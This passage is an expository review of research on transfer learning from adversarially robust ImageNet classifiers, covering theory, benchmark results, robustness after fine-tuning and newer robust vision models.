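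Utrera and colleagues also examined which training images affect a prediction most, using influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more during training. They fine-tuned three blocks of the robust and standard models on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images and found the most influential training image for each test image. This image belonged to the same class as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust model and 55.1% for the standard one. They noted that this gap is much larger than the roughly four-point difference in accuracy, and concluded that the robust model learns from examples that people would also find similar.

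This result does not show why adversarial training produces features that transfer well to CIFAR-10. For the usual losses, the most influential image is also the nearest neighbour under a particular measure of similarity. The result therefore means that CIFAR-10 images of the same class lie closer together in the robust model, which is roughly what one would expect if its features transfer well.

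### Worst-case and random perturbations

Training on altered images does not seem to fully explain why robust models transfer better. Utrera and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise, limited to the same ℓ2 length of 3 as their adversarial perturbations. It transferred better than the standard model to all six target datasets, but clearly less well than the adversarially trained models. It also lost much less ImageNet accuracy, scoring 74.02% against 57.90% for the main robust model. The group trained the noise model but not the standard one, so differences in training settings may account for part of the difference in transfer between them.

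Terzi and colleagues' analysis suggests why random noise has less effect. Consider how strongly the features respond to a small change in each direction of pixel space. For a perturbation of length ε in an image with n pixel values, the resulting changes in the features are approximately

$$\text{worst case: }\ \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\qquad\qquad \text{random: }\ \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n}{n}$$

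where each λ measures sensitivity in one direction and λmax is the largest of them. Adversarial training penalises the most sensitive direction, while random noise penalises the average. If a network were sensitive in only one of the 150,528 directions of an ImageNet-sized picture, random noise would exert 1/150,528 of the pressure.

Terzi and colleagues argued that this penalty limits the information a classifier effectively uses about its source images, which lowers accuracy on the source task. Yet one can still reconstruct an image from robust features, so details that the source task did not need remain available to a new task. This gives a reason to expect gains on distant tasks but, as the paper acknowledges, does not establish that those details are the right ones for any particular task.

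### A linear model in which adversarial training selects the clearest tasks

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, built a simplified model in which they could prove a benefit. There are T source tasks, each with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An example from task t is

$$x = y\,B a_t + \eta$$

Here x has p dimensions and η is random noise. The matrix B, which is the same for every task, maps a much smaller space of r dimensions into the p-dimensional one. The vector aₜ gives the direction in the smaller space that separates the classes of task t. Since the noise has about the same size everywhere, the length of aₜ determines the signal-to-noise ratio. Good transfer requires an accurate estimate of the shared subspace, after which learning a new task requires estimating only r numbers instead of p.

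The standard method computes mₜ, the average of y times x over the n examples of a task, and rescales it to length one. This gives a noisy estimate of the task's direction. The method then finds the r-dimensional subspace that best fits the T estimates. Under an ℓ2 attack, the classifier βₜ for each task, whose length may not exceed one, instead minimises

$$-\langle \beta_t, m_t\rangle + \varepsilon\,\|\beta_t\|_2$$

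because the attacker's best move is to push each example directly against βₜ. If mₜ is longer than ε, the solution is the same as before. If mₜ is shorter than ε, the solution is zero, and the task drops out of the estimate of the subspace.

When all tasks have the same signal-to-noise ratio, this cannot help, because ε discards either none of them or all of them. Deng and colleagues also proved that the standard method's error is then within a factor of about √r of the best possible, which leaves little room for improvement. When the ratios differ, an ε between the weak and the strong tasks discards the weak ones, whose estimated directions are mostly noise. The remaining tasks give a more accurate estimate of the subspace if they are numerous and varied enough to cover it.

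The theorem compares the excess risk on the target task, meaning the extra loss relative to the best possible linear classifier. With n′ target examples and target signal strength α, the bounds are, up to constant factors:

$$\text{standard: }\ \alpha\sqrt{\frac{r+\log n}{n'}}+\sqrt{\frac{r^2p}{nT}}\qquad\quad \text{adversarial: }\ \alpha\sqrt{\frac{r+\log n}{n'}}+\frac{1}{\alpha_T}\sqrt{\frac{r^2p}{nT}}$$

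The term with n′ comes from learning the new last layer, and adversarial training does not change it. The other term comes from errors in the shared subspace, and adversarial training shrinks it by a factor of α_T, the signal strength of the strong source tasks. The theorem assumes that α_T grows with the number of tasks. A second theorem covers ℓ∞ attacks, which set small entries of each βₜ to zero. If only about s of the p input values carry any signal, the subspace term then falls from r√(p/nT) to r√(s²/nT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is a large reduction when s² is much smaller than p.

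In the model, adversarial training can hurt performance on the source tasks and still improve transfer. It is doubtful how far this explains the ImageNet results. The model's networks are linear, and the method learns many separate source tasks, whereas ImageNet is a single task with 1,000 classes. The theorem compares upper bounds, so the standard method's real error may be smaller than its bound. Part of the gain also comes from a weakness of the standard method, which rescales every estimate to length one and so gives weak and strong tasks equal weight. Keeping the original lengths would favour the strong tasks even without adversarial training.

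In this model, a better subspace helps every target task that shares it, which doesn't explain why the same robust ResNet-50 gains 21 points on CIFAR-100 and loses 11 on Birdsnap. Deng and colleagues' main experiments don't test this because they transfer from ImageNet to the CIFAR datasets. They do show that robust training still helps when source data is scarce. With a tenth of ImageNet, training ResNet-18 at ε = 1 raised fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.0% to 82.8%.

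### Regularisation as an alternative explanation

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, argued that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for better transfer. They attributed better transfer to regularisation, meaning any constraint that narrows the range of functions a network can learn. Adversarial training is one such constraint.

They first gave an example in which robustness has no effect on transfer. Suppose all real images lie on a thin surface within the space of possible pixel values. Accuracy on the source and target tasks then depends only on what the network does on that surface. Resistance to attack also depends on what the network does nearby, because an attacker can move an image off the surface. Changing the network's behaviour off the surface could therefore make it far more or less robust without affecting transfer.

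Their main theorem concerns the *relative* transfer loss τ, which is the loss on the target task, after fitting the best new last layer, minus the loss on the source task. Let F be the set of feature extractors f that the training method can produce, g a last layer, and ℓ_S and ℓ_T the average losses on the source and target. Then

$$\tau \;\le\; d_F \;=\; \sup_{f\in F}\Big|\inf_{g}\ell_S(g\circ f)-\inf_{g}\ell_T(g\circ f)\Big|$$

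Each feature extractor in the set F has a source loss and a target loss, each measured with the best last layer for that task. The largest difference between the two losses over F limits how much worse the loss can be on the target task than on the source task. Stronger regularisation makes F smaller, so this largest difference cannot increase. Xu and colleagues also proved that, for an optimal training method, some target task always reaches the limit. For other targets the true difference may be much smaller, so lowering the limit need not improve transfer to a particular dataset.

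The experiments transferred ResNet-18 models from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to SVHN by retraining only the last layer. One set forced the weights of the original last layer to be large during source training, which tends to make the features small. Relative transfer improved while accuracy under attack fell, with a correlation of about −0.9 between the two. Blurring the ImageNet training images, or shrinking and enlarging them, also improved relative transfer to CIFAR-10. Rotating or shifting the images, which does not count as regularisation under the theory, had no clear effect.

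The relative measure makes these results look stronger than they are. Xu and colleagues subtracted source accuracy from target accuracy and compared the difference with that of a standard model. A model can therefore score higher by losing accuracy on the source. In Salman and colleagues' results for ResNet-18, ImageNet accuracy falls by 16.7 points between ε = 0 and ε = 3, and fixed-feature accuracy on Pets falls by 13.3. Transfer to Pets still improves by 3.4 points on the relative measure.

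The absolute accuracies in Xu and colleagues' appendix support the more modest claim that a model can transfer better without being more robust, but that stronger regularisation does not reliably improve accuracy on the new task. Most of the regularisers and image alterations, used alone, could improve on the standard model's target accuracy, and some settings also beat the adversarially trained model. In other cases, such as strong Jacobian regularisation, which directly penalises the features' sensitivity to the input, target accuracy fell because the source model had become too inaccurate.

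The experiments also cover only targets with tiny images. Xu and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 as the target for ImageNet because Salman and colleagues had found the strongest link with robustness there. Blurring the source images makes them resemble the enlarged CIFAR ones, so the gain from blurring fits the resolution explanation equally well. Regularisation and robustness are also not fully separate explanations, because Xu and colleagues themselves treat adversarial training, for small enough perturbations, as a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input.

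*Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) pre-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without a penalty that limits how strongly the feature layers can amplify changes in their input. After transfer to CIFAR-10, with only tiny adjustments to those layers, all the models reached about 96% accuracy, but it took substantially larger perturbations to make the regularised ones fail. Regularising the source model therefore improved robustness on the new task without visibly improving accuracy, although at 96% there was little room for improvement.

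## The released models and their later use

### What the team released

Salman and colleagues released all the ImageNet models from their study. The paper's tables list 67, including the standard ones (ε = 0).

| Norm | Architectures | Values of ε | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WRN-50-2, WRN-50-4 | 0, and nine values from 0.01 to 5 | 40 |
| ℓ2 | DenseNet-161, ResNeXt-50, VGG16, MobileNet-v2, ShuffleNet, MNASNet | 0, 3 | 12 |
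| ℓ∞ | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WRN-50-2 | 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 15 |

Salman and colleagues trained every model in the graded series for 90 passes through ImageNet, in batches of 512 images, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 passes. Because these settings are the same throughout, a researcher can study how robustness affects a network's features by looking for a trend across ten ResNet-50s that differ only in ε. If the robust and standard models came from different laboratories, a difference between them might only reflect their training settings, which Kornblith and colleagues had found to matter a great deal for fixed-feature transfer.

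A trend across ε can still be misleading, because ImageNet accuracy falls as ε rises. Comparing models from different parts of the release helps a little. For example, a researcher can compare the two norms at nearly equal ImageNet accuracy by using the ResNet-50s trained at ε = 3 in the ℓ2 norm (62.83%) and ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm (63.86%).

The team first released the code and models through GitHub. On 7 July 2023, Salman uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023). The weights carry the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. BenjoCowley reported in an undated post there, *Link to code is broken*, that the GitHub link no longer worked and asked for another way to reach the code. Without the code, the 2020 experiments would be harder to repeat, but not impossible, since most of the architectures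 are standard and the paper's appendix gives the transfer settings.

### Measured resistance to attack

The best-documented use of the checkpoints is as reference points for robustness. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. For ImageNet, the attacks may change each colour value by up to 4/255.

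RobustBench includes three of the 2020 models, and their ImageNet accuracies match those of the ℓ∞ models trained at 4/255. Under AutoAttack, the WRN-50-2 classifies 38.14% of images correctly, the ResNet-50 34.96% and the ResNet-18 25.32%. A standard ResNet-50 scores 0.00%, and the ResNet-50 from the lab's earlier robustness package scores 29.22%.

The ResNet-50 result also seems easy to reproduce. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained their own ResNet-50 with a similar 90-pass recipe as part of *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit from Alibaba. Their model scored 65.1% on unaltered images and 34.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 64.02% and 34.96% for the 2020 model.

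RobustBench also ranks models on common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, which are not designed to fool the model. The adversarially trained WRN-50-2 scores 36.09%, slightly below the standard ResNet-50's 39.48%, and each model loses about half of its ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training at this strength therefore gives a large gain against attacks but almost none against these corruptions, even on the source task.

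### Comparison with human vision

Engstrom and colleagues argued that robust features are closer to the ones people use. Some later experiments are consistent with this. For example, images optimised to change a robust network's output also affected people's judgments and the responses of monkey neurons. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, pointed out that such effects require only a partial match between network and brain. They tested whether robust classifiers also draw the boundaries between categories where people do.

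One study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust classifiers confidently labeled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, giving ten judgments per picture. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

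The average score over the four models has to be 50%, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. The score near 50% is therefore less damning than it looks. The test could have shown that one model agreed with people much more often than the rest, but none did.

The better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. Reznik and colleagues took them from the top 24 on RobustBench in February 2025, leaving out seven that were related to the generating models. The 2020 WRN-50-2 is 24th in RobustBench's published list, so it was probably one of the 17. On average, these models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust models thus match some of people's judgments on these difficult pictures, but a clear gap remains, even in models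 far more robust than those of 2020.

### Whether robustness survives transfer

Salman and colleagues measured only ordinary accuracy on the new tasks. Whether a model also stays resistant to attack depends mainly on how much of it the user retrains. Suppose the frozen network turns an image x into features f(x), and the new last layer gives a class the score w·f(x), where w is a list of weights. A perturbation δ can change this score by at most

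$$|w\cdot f(x+\delta)-w\cdot f(x)|\;\le\;\|w\|_2\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2$$

Adversarial training on ImageNet tends to keep the second factor on the right small. Fixed-feature transfer leaves the network f unchanged, so some resistance should carry over, unless the new layer needs very large weights to separate the classes. Full-network transfer changes f as well. Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes accuracy on unaltered images only, so the network can start using a brittle pattern again if it helps to predict the new labels.

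Experiments in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* fit this account. Shafahi and colleagues varied how many blocks of layers they retrained in a robust network. According to the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), robustness on the new task was similar or better when they retrained only the last layer and the batch normalisation, but fell sharply when they retrained more blocks. They then used a method from lifelong learning, which aims to train a network on a new task without erasing what it learned before. This kept the robustness and closed the gap in ordinary accuracy with a standard source model.

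Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, asked the same question about common corruptions. They compared four ImageNet models of similar size: a standard ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained on artificially altered images (one with ANT, the other with DeepAugment+AugMix), and Swin-T, a small vision transformer with no special robustness training. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. The table gives the percentage of its normal score that each model lost under corruption when Yamada and Otani froze the backbone and trained only the rest of the system. COCO tests object detection, and ADE20K tests semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with one of 150 classes.

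| Backbone | COCO: noise | COCO: blur | COCO: digital | COCO: weather | ADE20K: noise | ADE20K: blur | ADE20K: digital | ADE20K: weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 36.09 | 44.00 | 21.17 | 17.59 | 48.98 | 29.42 | 17.01 | 25.68 |
| ANT | 21.90 | 39.25 | 17.70 | 16.22 | 17.78 | 23.41 | 12.99 | 25.62 |
| DeepAugment+AugMix | 16.39 | 29.25 | 15.49 | 11.27 | 20.07 | 19.47 | 13.01 | 19.12 |
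| Swin-T | 18.01 | 38.18 | 17.90 | 10.12 | 13.57 | 23.50 | 16.42 | 14.28 |

Robustness carried over when the backbone was frozen. Both specially trained ResNets lost less performance than the standard one in every column, though ANT barely helped against weather effects. When Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the whole network, these two models kept some of their advantage in detection and segmentation, but Swin-T became the most robust of the four. On CIFAR-10, the standard ResNet-50 was the most robust.

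Yamada and Otani's explanation is that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights, but not robustness that comes from the architecture. This is plausible, but vision transformers are usually trained with stronger data augmentation than ResNets, so the transformers' robustness may not come entirely from their architecture. Yamada and Otani also concluded that the robustness of adversarially trained networks does not transfer to new tasks.

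### Adversarial fine-tuning

The direct remedy is to use adversarial training on the new task as well, which means solving the min-max problem again with the target data. This takes much longer than ordinary fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned Swin-B, a larger relative of Swin-T, on Caltech-256. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights took 2.26 hours on one A100 processor, and adversarial fine-tuning with a seven-step attack took 13.50 hours. When only the last layer was trained, adversarial training still took 11.98 hours, compared with 0.71 hours for ordinary training. Most of the time goes to finding the perturbations, and each attack step runs through the whole network however few weights are being trained.

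Zhao and Bagchi tried replacing the seven steps with a single large one, which moves every colour value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. When a network trains from scratch, one-step training often fails suddenly, leaving the network resistant to the one-step attack but with almost no resistance to stronger ones. When training started from robust ImageNet weights, the method was stable at the usual limits of 4/255 and 8/255. Across five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning Swin-B, it took a quarter of the time and lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. At 16/255, it failed when all the weights were trained, but it stayed stable up to 32/255 when only the last layer was trained.

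Their results also show that the best way to fine-tune depends on the target. The table gives Swin-B's accuracy after seven-step adversarial fine-tuning at 4/255, first on unaltered images and then under a ten-step attack. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen network.

| Target dataset | All weights | Last layer only | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 81.12 / 64.52 | 86.80 / 71.41 | 89.37 / 74.76 |
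| Stanford Dogs | 69.11 / 39.28 | 91.47 / 68.96 | 89.36 / 67.28 |
| Flowers | 85.35 / 68.37 | 81.28 / 62.37 | 83.53 / 66.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.74 / 83.99 | 89.25 / 62.70 | 97.50 / 82.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.19 / 54.56 | 71.03 / 44.02 | 84.21 / 57.47 |

Retraining all the weights instead of only the last layer lowers robust accuracy by 30 points on Stanford Dogs, whose pictures come from ImageNet, but raises it by 21 points on CIFAR-10. The original robust features suit the dog pictures, so changing them does mostly harm, but they need some adapting for the tiny CIFAR images. Adapters do fairly well on all five datasets.

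Much of the damage on Stanford Dogs seems to come from the randomly initialised last layer, whose early errors may cause large changes in the rest of the network. When Zhao and Bagchi adversarially trained the last layer before unfreezing the other weights, accuracy under attack rose from 39.28% to 64.64%.

The ten-step attack makes these models look more robust than they are. Under AutoAttack, on a sample of 1,000 images, the Stanford Dogs model with a retrained last layer scores 52.8%, down from 68.96% under the ten-step attack. Retraining all the weights still gives by far the lowest score, 32.4%, but adapters now score 56.6%, slightly better than retraining the last layer.

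### Newer robust models

Much stronger robust models had since become available, so Zhao and Bagchi did not start from the 2020 checkpoints. The table compares some of these stronger models with the 2020 models, using Croce and colleagues' figures for unaltered ImageNet images and for AutoAttack at 4/255. The newest entries in their list date from 2024. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, and ViT is the original vision transformer.

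| Model | Year | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | – | 76.52 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 2020 | 64.02 | 34.96 |
| WRN-50-2, Salman and colleagues | 2020 | 68.46 | 38.14 |
| WRN-50-2, with filtered training data | 2024 | 68.76 | 40.60 |
| ViT-B | 2022 | 68.38 | 34.40 |
| ViT-B with ConvStem | 2023 | 76.30 | 54.66 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 2023 | 72.72 | 49.46 |
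| ConvNeXt-L | 2023 | 78.02 | 58.48 |
| Swin-L | 2023 | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| Swin-L, with masked-image pre-training | 2023 | 78.62 | 59.68 |

The best of these models resists attack on about 60% of images, against 38% for the best 2020 entry. It is also more accurate on unaltered images than a standard ResNet-50. Size explains part of the improvement, since Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L have nearly 200 million weights and ResNet-50 has about 25 million. But ConvNeXt-T is close to ResNet-50 in size, and its accuracy under attack is 14.5 points higher.

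Training and small design choices matter as much as the type of network. The two ViT-B entries differ by 20 points. The better one comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), which changed the training scheme and used a few convolutions, called a "ConvStem", in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. These changes helped even more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which the models had not been trained against. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues still described the 2023 Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as state of the art.

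These models are a better choice than the 2020 ones for anyone who wants resistance to attack. It is less clear that they give better ordinary accuracy on a new task. Reznik and colleagues' four main models were all trained with a limit of 4/255, while Salman and colleagues found that most photographic datasets did best with a very small ε. Zhao and Bagchi's experiments do not resolve this either, because they compare two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning that start from the same robust weights.

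The usual alternative is now a self-supervised encoder, a network that has learned general features from unlabelled images. An attacker can download a public encoder and craft images that mislead many systems built on it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents a defence that needs adversarial tuning only once and then serves several tasks. The defence combines two adversarially tuned public encoders with a third that the user trains on ordinary local images, and relies on whichever is more confident.

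For encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, this raised average ordinary accuracy on SVHN from 66.41% to 94.59%, but left it almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 (93.34% to 93.57%). The SVHN gain is weak evidence that robust features transfer better, since the third encoder learns directly from SVHN images and could account for most of the gain. A fair test would fine-tune robust and self-supervised versions of the same architecture on unaltered images from the same target datasets.
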